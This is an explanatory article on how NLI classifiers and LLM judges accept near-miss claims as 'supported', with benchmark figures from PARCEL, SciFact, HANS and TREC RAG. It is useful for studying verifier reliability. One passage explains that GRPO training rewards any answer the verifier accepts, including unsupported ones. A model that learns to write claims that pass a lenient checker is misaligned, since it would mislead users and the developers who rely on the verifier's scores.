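# Lenient entailment judgments by NLI and language-model fact verifiers

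## What a fact verifier decides and what a lenient verdict is

A fact verifier takes a source text and a claim and decides whether the source supports the claim. Developers use verifiers to check a summary against the original article, or a chatbot's answer against the pages it cites. They also use verifiers to score a language model's answers during training, so that the model becomes more likely to write what the verifier accepts.

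Two kinds of fact verifier are in common use. A natural-language-inference (NLI) classifier is trained to label the relation between two texts. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) that receives instructions, the source and the claim in a prompt and returns a verdict. Both accept some claims that the source supports only in part, or that merely share its topic. A verdict of "supported" is lenient when the claim does not meet the stated standard of support.

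### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

In NLI, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise, taken as true, establishes everything in the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing crowdworkers a photograph's caption without the photograph and asking for one new caption per label. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral. The neutral example also describes running animals and could well be true of the photograph, but the original caption doesn't establish that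 the dogs are puppies or that there is a stick.

People also agreed least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label about a tenth of the pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

Fact-checking research uses the same three categories under other names. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and mark each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. They told annotators to leave their own knowledge of the world out of the decision, whereas Bowman and colleagues had told workers to use it along with the caption. For example, given a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, they advised marking the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo because people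 can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call it a refutation.

Many applications need only a yes or a no, so *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency metrics on eleven datasets, merges the labels into two. Supported claims count as consistent, and refuted and neutral claims count as inconsistent. *TRUE* requires all the factual information in a text to agree with the source, whether or not the text is true in the real world. This is a reasonable statement of the strict reading of "support", though how strictly to read the term remains in dispute.

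### How the two devices reach a verdict

An NLI classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to one, and a separate rule converts them into a verdict. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest probability. Another common rule accepts the claim whenever the entailment probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives 0.45 to entailment, 0.50 to neutral and 0.05 to contradiction. The first rule returns "not enough evidence", while a threshold of 0.40 returns "supported". Lowering the threshold accepts more supported claims but also more unsupported ones, which is why *TRUE* reports performance across all possible thresholds as well as at one tuned value.

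The rule can matter more than the classifier. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, checked scientific and clinical claims by retrieving the five most relevant sentences from each source and running a classifier on every sentence separately. They weighted each sentence's probabilities by its relevance and added them up, which gave a total E for entailment and a total C for contradiction. The support score was then

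support score = E / (E + C)

and any claim that scored 0.52 or more counted as supported. The neutral probability appears nowhere in the formula. There was a sensible reason for leaving it out: if one sentence proves the claim and the other four are about something else, four neutral results would drown the proof.

For example, the correct label for one clinical claim was "not enough evidence", and neutral received 97% of the weighted probability. The support score leaves out neutral and compares only entailment, which had about 1.7%, with contradiction, which had about 1.3%. The score was therefore 0.551 and the verdict was "Support". Among the 978 not-enough-evidence claims that the system got wrong, 61.5% had more than 90% of their probability on neutral. The tuning could not have caught this problem, because Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues chose the threshold on 166 claims that were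 all either supported or contradicted, and counted every "not enough evidence" verdict on them as a mistake.

An LLM judge writes out its verdict, so it needs no such formula. In the same study, three small open models received all five sentences at once, with instructions to use only that evidence. The instructions told them to answer "Support" if the evidence clearly supported the claim and "Not Enough Evidence" if it established neither support nor contradiction. They also drew attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately".

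Other prompts define support differently. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers from a research competition for systems that write answers with citations. The model received one sentence and one cited passage and chose "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support". Its instructions were to consider whether "according to the citation" could accurately be put in front of the sentence, and to use its best judgment when unsure. The scale has no label for contradiction, and a partly supported sentence earns half a point in the final score.

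One of their examples is a sentence saying that the singer Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quoted an acquaintance who called her "way less naive" after a breakup. The human judge chose "No Support" and GPT-4o chose "Partial Support". Both verdicts are defensible, but a system that counts partial support as support would accept the sentence on the basis of GPT-4o's verdict.

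### Why long answers are checked claim by claim

Partial support is common because sentences contain several facts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 separate facts in eight sentences, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers argue that a "partial support" label for such sentences is subjective and can lead to low agreement between annotators. But an all-or-nothing rule gives zero both to a text with two-thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right.

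Min and colleagues therefore split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checked each one. A text's FActScore is the fraction of its atomic facts that the source supports. The method makes the strong assumption that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a given atomic fact. They picked biographies partly because this assumption roughly holds there.

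Language models usually do the splitting too, following instructions like those in *DecMetrics* (2025), which tell the model to cover the whole meaning without redundancy and replace pronouns with names. The split can introduce errors before any verifier runs. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998", which a bad split turns into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Almost any source would support both pieces, but the year of birth, the only thing worth checking, is lost. A split can also change a detail, such as turning a 0.25% rise in interest rates into a 0.5% rise.

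After the split, the verifier labels each claim separately. The labels vary by system. The pipeline in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual), and only "supported" counts in a claim's favour.

### One passage and six claims

An invented example makes the possible errors easier to keep apart. Neither the drug nor the trial exists. The whole source is this sentence:

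> In a 12-week trial of 240 adults, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg.

Systolic pressure is the higher number in a blood-pressure measurement, and diastolic pressure is the lower. The last column of the table gives the verdict under the strict reading, which requires the passage to establish everything in the claim.

| Claim | Relation to the passage | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
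| The drug lowered systolic blood pressure in a trial of 240 adults. | Fully supported | Supported |
| The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg and caused no serious side effects. | One conjunct missing | Not enough evidence |
| The drug lowered diastolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg. | Related concept substituted | Not enough evidence |
| High systolic blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. | Same topic, different fact | Not enough evidence |
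| The adults in the trial had high blood pressure. | Implied but unstated | Not enough evidence |
| The drug raised systolic blood pressure. | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The four claims in the middle are near-miss claims, which are close to the source in topic or wording but not fully supported by it. Splitting the side-effects claim helps because it separates the supported half from the unsupported half. Splitting doesn't help with the diastolic claim, which is already a single fact. The source doesn't contradict that claim either, since a drug can lower both pressures. The same reasoning applies to Shakira's citizenship.

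The stroke claim is true, and a verifier that draws on medical knowledge may accept it for that reason, although the passage contains nothing about strokes. The claim that the participants had high blood pressure is the hardest of the six to judge. The passage does not establish it, since some trials enrol healthy volunteers, but most readers would guess it because the trial tested a blood-pressure drug.

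Researchers build near-miss claims to test verifiers. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, started from supported claims about decisions of New York's highest court and had a language model, given the full decision, alter them so that the topic and vocabulary still matched. Some claims gained a plausible procedural detail that the decision omits, such as the length of a sentence. Others gained a relevant precedent that the court never cited, or a statement that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses. These are the same kind as the side-effects and diastolic claims. The benchmark also includes contradicted claims, some made by changing "affirmed" to "reversed".

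### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

The false entailment rate is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported:

false entailment rate = P(verdict is "supported" | claim is unsupported)

The false entailment rate is the verifier's false-positive rate, and Demir and Canbaz split it in two. One part is the rate at which the verifier accepts contradicted claims, such as the claim that the drug raised blood pressure. The other is the rate at which it accepts claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the diastolic claim. The overall rate depends on the proportion of each kind in the test. For example, a verifier that accepts 2% of contradicted claims and 30% of claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts has a false entailment rate of 16% when the two kinds are equally common. On a benchmark like Demir and Canbaz's, which has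 two contradicted claims for every one of the other kind, its rate is about 11%.

The false entailment rate differs from two figures that often go by similar names, the share of all verdicts that are false positives and the share of accepted claims that are unsupported. On the same benchmark, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false entailment rate of 10%. Three-quarters of the 3,396 claims were unsupported, so these errors made up about 7.5% of all its verdicts. The model accepted about 1,100 claims, of which about 250, or 23%, were unsupported.

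The last of these figures depends on the share of claims that are supported, even when the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts every supported claim and 10% of unsupported ones. If nine claims in ten are supported, about 1% of the claims it accepts are wrong. If one in ten is supported, the figure is 47%. A false entailment rate is also not enough on its own to judge a verifier, because one that rejects everything has a rate of zero. The false-negative rate measures the opposite error, as the share of supported claims that the verifier rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, defines the same pair of rates for training rewards.

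### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and a widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, say four summaries of the blood-pressure trial, and the verifier scores each one. The score can be a plain 1 or 0, or it can combine results for individual claims, as in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the reward adds up weighted terms for recall, precision and truthfulness along with some smaller ones. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. An update to the policy's weights makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.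 If all four answers get the same score, the group contributes no learning signal. Because only the verifier's scores enter this calculation, a summary that contains the diastolic claim and is accepted by the verifier receives the same +1 as a summary that the passage fully supports. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

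## How often near-miss claims are accepted as supported

Measured acceptance rates for near-miss claims range from under 4% to almost 90%. The spread comes partly from differences between verifiers and partly from how researchers produce the unsupported claims. If those claims are too easy to reject, a poor verifier can look perfect.

### Easy and hard ways to leave out the evidence

A test of "not enough evidence" has to pair each claim with some text. The easiest method is to use a fixed placeholder, and another is to use a passage about something else. In both cases a verifier can get the label right by detecting the placeholder or the change of topic, without comparing the claim with the source. A passage that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim removes this shortcut.

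Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how much the choice matters. They made several versions of SciFact, a collection of expert-written scientific claims that verifiers check against research abstracts. Each test version had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 claims without enough evidence, and only the evidence attached to those 61 changed. One version used a placeholder and another used unrelated passages. A third used passages that did not settle the claim but ranked high under BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query. A fourth used passages from papers cited for the claim, excluding the passages that prove or disprove it.

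They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model often used as an NLI classifier, on each version separately and tested it on all of them. The scores below are F1 scores for the "not enough evidence" label. F1 combines the share of such cases that the verifier finds with the share of its "not enough evidence" verdicts that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used in training | Tested on placeholders | Tested on unrelated passages | Tested on BM25 passages | Tested on cited papers |
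|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated passages | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| BM25 passages | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited papers | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The classifier in the first row had learned only to recognise the placeholder. It failed even on passages about a different subject. Two other classifiers, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both kinds of related passage in all five training runs of each model.

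An F1 of zero means that the classifier never gave the right label, but it doesn't show which wrong label it gave. To find out, Qiu and colleagues had two annotators check 250 of the related-but-insufficient pairs. They found that 10.8% were mislabeled, with the passage supporting the claim in about half of these and refuting it in the rest. After the review, 54 hard cases remained for testing. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa accepted 87% of them as supported and called the other 13% refuted. The acceptance rate fell to 57% with training on unrelated passages, 14% with BM25 passages and 7% with cited papers, although the classifier trained on cited papers also called a quarter of the cases refuted. The difference between 87% and 14% is far too large to be chance, but with only 54 cases the difference between 14% and 7% means little.

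For these verdicts, the placeholder-trained classifier gave an average probability of 54% to support, 45% to refutation and 1.3% to "not enough evidence". It therefore put almost all the probability on the passage settling the claim, but on average only slightly favored support over refutation. A pipeline that outputs only the most probable label would report that split as "supported", without showing how narrow the lead was.

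Prompted language models initially do better. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, recognised 96% of the 54 hard cases without any training on the task, partly because it overused the label "not enough evidence", giving it in 45% of its verdicts on the test set when 34.5% would have been right. It recognised 1% of the hard cases after fine-tuning on placeholders, but 90% after fine-tuning on the two harder kinds of evidence. The collapse therefore came from the training examples, not the type of model.

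Some kinds of related evidence are easier to reject than others. When Qiu and colleagues tested single short sentences from the paper that contained the true evidence, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa correctly rejected 90% of them. These sentences averaged 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 217 for the harder passages, so DeBERTa probably rejected them because such short evidence resembled the placeholder. With the same training, RoBERTa rejected 53% and SciBERT rejected none.

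The last variant, which is close to partial support, uses HoVer, a set of claims that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers removed one necessary fact from the evidence. One claim was that Brett Herron's team competes in two named rugby competitions. With one supporting fact missing, a placeholder-trained verifier gave "supported" a probability of 98%. Across the test, it accepted 43% of the incomplete cases, against 10% for a verifier trained on incomplete cases. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so in some cases the remaining facts may have been enough to support the claim.

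### Seven language models on New York court decisions

PARCEL, the legal benchmark by Demir and Canbaz, uses none of the easy methods, because its unsupported claims stay on the topic of the court decision. The claims imitate the short bracketed notes that American lawyers put after a citation to explain what the cited case held or why it matters.

Demir and Canbaz extracted more than 700 real notes from 85 briefs and kept 180 that took some legal reasoning to verify. A language model then used these as examples to write 849 supported claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025. It altered those claims to produce 1,698 contradicted ones and 849 that the decision neither supports nor contradicts, which the researchers label "not found".

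The model wrote the contradicted claims by swapping a name for another in the same decision, reversing the outcome, changing a condition (such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"), or crediting the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. The not-found claims added a detail that wasn't in the decision, such as an uncited precedent or an argument that the court supposedly declined to address.

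Seven language models then received each decision with one claim and a brief instruction to choose among the three labels. They accepted 97.8% of the supported claims, 15.4% of the not-found claims and 4.3% of the contradicted ones.

| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.37% | 3.67% | 97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% | 95% |
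| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.95% | 12.60% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% | 81% |

Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the not-found claims, which raised the average for those claims to 15.4%. Without that model, the average is 9.9%, while the average for contradicted claims stays at 4.3%. Most of these models still accepted not-found claims more often than contradicted ones, but by less than the averages for all models suggest. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the gap is 0.3 percentage points, too small to count as a difference.

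The results for Llama 3.3 70B also show why accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model accepts near-miss claims. Llama accepted contradicted claims, which make up half of the benchmark, at about the average rate. A test made only of supported and contradicted claims would have ranked it close to the other models.

A language model wrote all the claims, and each label comes from the instruction that produced the claim. Demir and Canbaz report no human audit of the labels. They read by hand only the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong, to see why. Label errors matter most for the models with the lowest rates. If the decision actually supports 3% or 4% of the claims labelled not-found, those errors alone could account for Gemini 3 Flash Preview's whole rate. The review of SciFact pairs found more mislabelling than that, though in a different kind of data. Mislabelling could not plausibly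 explain Llama's 49%.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the best result, but its lead over the other six models may be partly an artefact. The paper names it as the model that extracted the example notes, and it appears to have written the claims too. Claims may be easier for a model to label if it generated them itself.

### Which claims got through

Invented precedents were the hardest of the not-found claims on average. The seven models labelled 72% of them correctly, compared with 80% of the claims about an argument the court never discussed and 81% of the claims with an invented detail. The errors include not-found claims that a model labelled as contradicted rather than supported, which made up 5.4% of not-found claims overall.

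The ranking again depends on Llama, which got only 24% of the invented precedents right. The other six models averaged about 83% on invented precedents, 84% on undiscussed arguments and 89% on invented details, so the first two are practically tied. No single kind of missing evidence seems to be hardest for every model. Invented precedents were hardest for three of the seven (GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Llama). Undiscussed arguments were hardest for another three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got just 66% of them right, and invented details were hardest for Qwen3.

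The models correctly labelled 97% of the contradicted claims in which a condition had changed and 96% of those in which the outcome had changed. They did worst, at 86%, on claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissent or the reverse. Such a claim can match a passage in the decision almost word for word, so labelling it correctly depends on identifying which judge wrote the passage.

The models also tended to fail on the same claims. For 290 claims, or 8.5% of the benchmark, at least three of the seven models gave the wrong label. The count falls to 158 claims for at least four models, 75 for at least five, 27 for at least six, and 8 for all seven. These counts include every kind of error, not just lenient verdicts. If each model had made mistakes independently, at its own overall error rate, three or more would have mislabelled the same claim only about 50 times, and all seven would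 almost never have done so. Some claims are evidently harder than others for all the models, or have the wrong label in the benchmark.

Demir and Canbaz see the steep fall from 290 to 8 as a sign that most errors are specific to individual models, and suggest that voting could help. The counts only modestly support this suggestion, because a majority vote could still be wrong on as many as 158 claims (4.7%), while the best single model was wrong on about 3%.

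In another legal benchmark from the same year, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, including citations to real cases for holdings that those cases don't contain. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, caught 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings. The 16.8% it missed isn't comparable to PARCEL's 15.4%, because every PARCEL verdict came from a model that had the full text, while this agent had to pick out each citation and find the decision before it could compare anything. Liu and colleagues trace some of its failures to decisions and page numbers that it couldn't get, so a miss in their test may mean that the agent never had the source.

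### Comparisons with human judges

Claims built to fool a verifier may be harder than the ones language models ordinarily write, or just different from them. Thakur and colleagues used ordinary output, the answers that 45 competing systems wrote to questions from Bing's search logs. Human judges employed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labelled sentences by how well the first passage cited supported them, and GPT-4o labelled the same sentence-passage pairs. The judges labelled 6,742 pairs, from 22 of the 36 questions, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14 questions, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

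When the human judges couldn't see GPT-4o's label, they chose the same one of the three labels as GPT-4o for 56% of pairs. When they could see it, agreement rose to 72%. The increase is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are accurate, because people tend to keep a suggested answer and the two comparisons used different questions.

When they disagreed, GPT-4o tended to be more lenient than the human judges. In the from-scratch group, the human judges gave "No Support" to 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o gave it to 18%. The most common disagreement, 15.1% of all pairs, was GPT-4o choosing "Partial Support" where the person had chosen "No Support". This figure is close to PARCEL's 15.4%, but it is a share of all pairs rather than of the unsupported ones.

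The published totals can be used to calculate rates that resemble a false entailment rate. Where the human judge had found no support, GPT-4o chose partial support 44% of the time and full support 17% of the time. Where the human judge had found partial support, GPT-4o chose full support 40% of the time. If only full support counts as "supported", GPT-4o accepted about 27% of the sentences that the human judges would have rejected. Across all pairs, GPT-4o chose a higher label than the human judge about 31% of the time and a lower one about 13% of the time.

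All of these rates take the human label as correct, but Thakur and colleagues have evidence that it was often wrong. They took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the human judge disagreed and had an independent person label them from scratch. Among the pairs that the original judge had also labelled from scratch, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. In one case, the original judge chose "No Support" even though the passage, like the sentence being checked, gives the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and describes their romance as age-appropriate. The researchers found that human judges often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

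Some of GPT-4o's apparent leniency was therefore due to tired or hurried human judges being too strict. But the review also found sentences that GPT-4o labeled as partially supported only because the passage shared their theme. A single independent judge can't settle how the errors divide between GPT-4o and the original judges. The data do show that GPT-4o's labels were more lenient than the original judges' and that the two disagreed most often over the middle label, partial support. GPT-4o and the human judges still ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, which can happen when a judge is lenient toward every system by a similar amount.

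Earlier models also showed this tendency. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven existing datasets of claims and cited evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, mostly labelled by people. It reports false positives as a share of all examples, so the figures given here are doubled to show the share of unsupported claims that were accepted. GPT-4, when instructed to reason before answering, accepted 20% of unsupported claims on one set of short factual answers and 53% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in various fields. In a typical mistake, GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that a party leader had become a traitor, when the evidence described him as falling out of favour with the regime.

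The labels in that benchmark had problems too. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed 26.8% of them to annotators and the model seeing different evidence, since the annotators had often read the entire web page and the model had only an extract. Some of the "unsupported" labels also look strict. Annotators rejected the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars* because the extract didn't give her first name, although it included the title of that season and named "Pickler" as a winner. These models are long out of date, and the figures are mainly of historical interest.

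### Answers with one fact missing

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a test that isolates partial support, which PARCEL and AttributionBench do not. They took the facts needed to answer a question from a knowledge graph, a database of single facts such as "this actor appears in this film", and deleted some so that the rest supported only part of the answer. ChatGPT then turned the remaining facts into a readable citation. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation confirms only that Ledger stars in the film and doesn't mention who plays Patrick.

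Of the almost 24,000 cases in the test set, 5,065 are labelled partially supportive, and the rest are labelled supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had the best F1 on the partially supportive label, at 0.456, compared with its 0.771 on the supportive label. Most open models stayed below 0.3 on partial support. A low F1 doesn't show which wrong labels the evaluators chose, but Hu and colleagues report that they often labelled partially supportive evidence as supportive.

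The same study also measured the direction of the errors. In 200 partially supported answers, human annotators found that the citation supported an average of 58% of the separate facts in each answer. GPT-4 judged 84% supported, Llama 3 70B 85% and GPT-3.5 93%. Even if GPT-4 accepted every supported fact, it must also have accepted about six in ten of the unsupported ones to reach 84%.

Each fact was already separate when the models judged it, so claim splitting didn't prevent lenient verdicts on these answers. But AutoIS, an older evaluator trained on NLI data, credited too few of the facts (44%). The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

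### From acceptance rates to wrong claims

Some of these rates can be compared within a study, but not across studies. PARCEL's seven models judged identical claims, so their rates are comparable with one another. PARCEL's rates for contradicted and not-found claims are also comparable, since both kinds started from the same supported claims. The SciFact classifiers all judged the same 54 cases. But the 15% rate on court decisions and the 14% rate on scientific abstracts come from different sources, different ways of making near misses and different checks on the labels, so they don't show that a DeBERTa classifier trained on BM25 passages matches the average language model. F1 scores and shares of all pairs are different quantities and can't be compared with these rates.

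The share of accepted claims that are wrong also depends on how many near misses go in. Suppose a system writes 100 claims, of which 60 are supported and 40 are near misses, and the verifier accepts 98% of the supported claims and 15% of the near misses, which is roughly the PARCEL average:

supported claims accepted = 60 × 0.98 = 58.8

near misses accepted = 40 × 0.15 = 6

share of accepted claims that are wrong = 6 / (58.8 + 6) = 9.3%

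The verifier reduces the share of unsupported claims from 40% to about 9%. With an acceptance rate of 49%, like Llama's on the not-found claims, 19.6 near misses get through and 25% of the accepted claims are unsupported. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rate of 3.67%, only 2.4% of the accepted claims are unsupported. With the placeholder-trained classifier's rate of 87%, the share is 37%, so the user would be hardly better off than with no verifier, even though this classifier scored perfectly on the test that matched its training.

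## The view that verifiers respond to shared words and topic

One explanation for lenient verdicts is that verifiers have learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In common NLI training data, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed, so a classifier can score well by checking for shared words. It will then accept near-miss claims, which share many words with the source. The evidence for this is strong for small NLI classifiers and weaker for LLM judges.

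### Why counting shared words works in training

Many NLI classifiers are trained on MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 392,702 training pairs. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses, and they could quickly produce a sentence that must be true by shortening or rearranging the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. A classifier that ignored meaning and answered "entailment" for all these pairs would be right 89% of the time.

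They call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic. Two narrower versions of it are right about 95% of the time.

| Heuristic | What the classifier assumes a premise entails | Training pairs for and against | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from its words | 2,158 and 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 and 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
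| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | 1,004 and 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, without learning that shared words don't guarantee entailment. That leaves 128 examples, about one in 3,000 training pairs, from which it could learn this.

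### HANS and the classifiers of 2019

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether classifiers had learned these rules. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and every premise contains all the words of its hypothesis. Half the hypotheses are entailed. A classifier that relies only on shared words accepts all of them, so it gets only the entailed pairs right. The vocabulary keeps every sentence plausible so that a classifier can't reject a hypothesis merely for being odd, as it could with "The book read the student."

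The four classifiers in the study, all trained on MNLI, behaved almost exactly like that. They accepted nearly all the entailed hypotheses, but their accuracy on the others was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the four was BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Averaged over the published results for each template, BERT was right on about 12% of the non-entailed pairs, a false entailment rate of 88%. It accepted every hypothesis that swapped the premise's subject and object, such as "The artist mentioned the senators" for the premise "The senators mentioned the artist". It did best on clauses that follow words such as "if" and "unless", where it was right half the time.

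Crowdworkers also found the sentences hard, but they did not lean toward judging pairs as entailed. They averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97%, so the labels are mostly correct.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data and retrained the classifiers. Most of them now did very well on HANS, which suggests that the training data had caused much of the failure. The improvement didn't always extend to new kinds of sentence. In one experiment, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on them. It correctly rejected every inference like the one from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" to "The senators ran". But it was now too strict with other sentences, and rejected 97% of valid inferences such as the one from "Because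 the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran".

### What later models score

Small classifiers still learn the shortcut when developers train them in the usual way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 85% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Training the model with a method that finds shortcuts and teaches it not to use them raised that HANS score to 54%, which is close to guessing, and results varied widely between runs. The fine-tuned classifiers in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment. Since only half the pairs are entailed, they must have mislabelled at least 89% of the non-entailed pairs.

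Results vary more among prompted language models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, without examples in the prompt. The table shows their accuracy in percent, with the 2019 BERT for comparison.

| Model | Entailed pairs, average | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
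|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 | 84 | 58 | 40 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 | 98 | 49 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 96 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 100 | 74 | 80 |

LLaMA2-Chat-13B shows nearly the same pattern as BERT. Mistral-7B does almost as well as GPT-4 on the non-entailed pairs, but it also rejected nearly half of the entailed ones, so much of its score comes from a general tendency to reject pairs. GPT-4 accepted almost all the entailed pairs and none of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, so it cannot be simply counting shared words. But it accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Some of these contain sentences that people also tend to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", so the errors may come from difficult grammar as much as from shared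 words.

Another result fits the explanation from training data. When Yuan and colleagues put three MNLI examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from 35–54%, depending on the heuristic, to below 4%, while it accepted nearly every entailed pair. GPT-4 barely changed on two of the heuristics and improved on the third. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few examples can also bias a weak model toward one label for reasons unrelated to shared words. In other models, however, examples helped. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that they greatly improved the accuracy of Llama and Mistral base models, which have had no training to follow instructions.

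Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two Llama-style models for HANS sentences and found few or none, which is evidence against those models having memorised HANS. They didn't check GPT-4, which could still have memorised it, and all the language models in the table are now old. Still, the trend from BERT to GPT-4 goes against the idea that every verifier relies on word overlap.

### Accusations, expectations and broken sentences

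HANS sentences are artificial, and few real claims consist entirely of words from the source. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary material in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. Two language models extracted short statements from 30 sentences about everyday situations, and people judged each statement factual, deducible or wrong. The researchers then tested a version of DeBERTa trained on MNLI on the same statements, using the original sentence as the premise.

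The classifier gave high entailment probabilities to several statements that people had called wrong:

- From "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", it accepted "girl steals".
- From a sentence in which Robin tells Kai that she loves Kai's outfit, because she knows Kai wants her to like it, it accepted that Robin loves the outfit.
- From a sentence about a man who anticipated cold weather on his trip, it accepted that he experienced cold weather.
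- From a sentence that mentioned a bar, it accepted "Bar is at", which isn't a complete statement.

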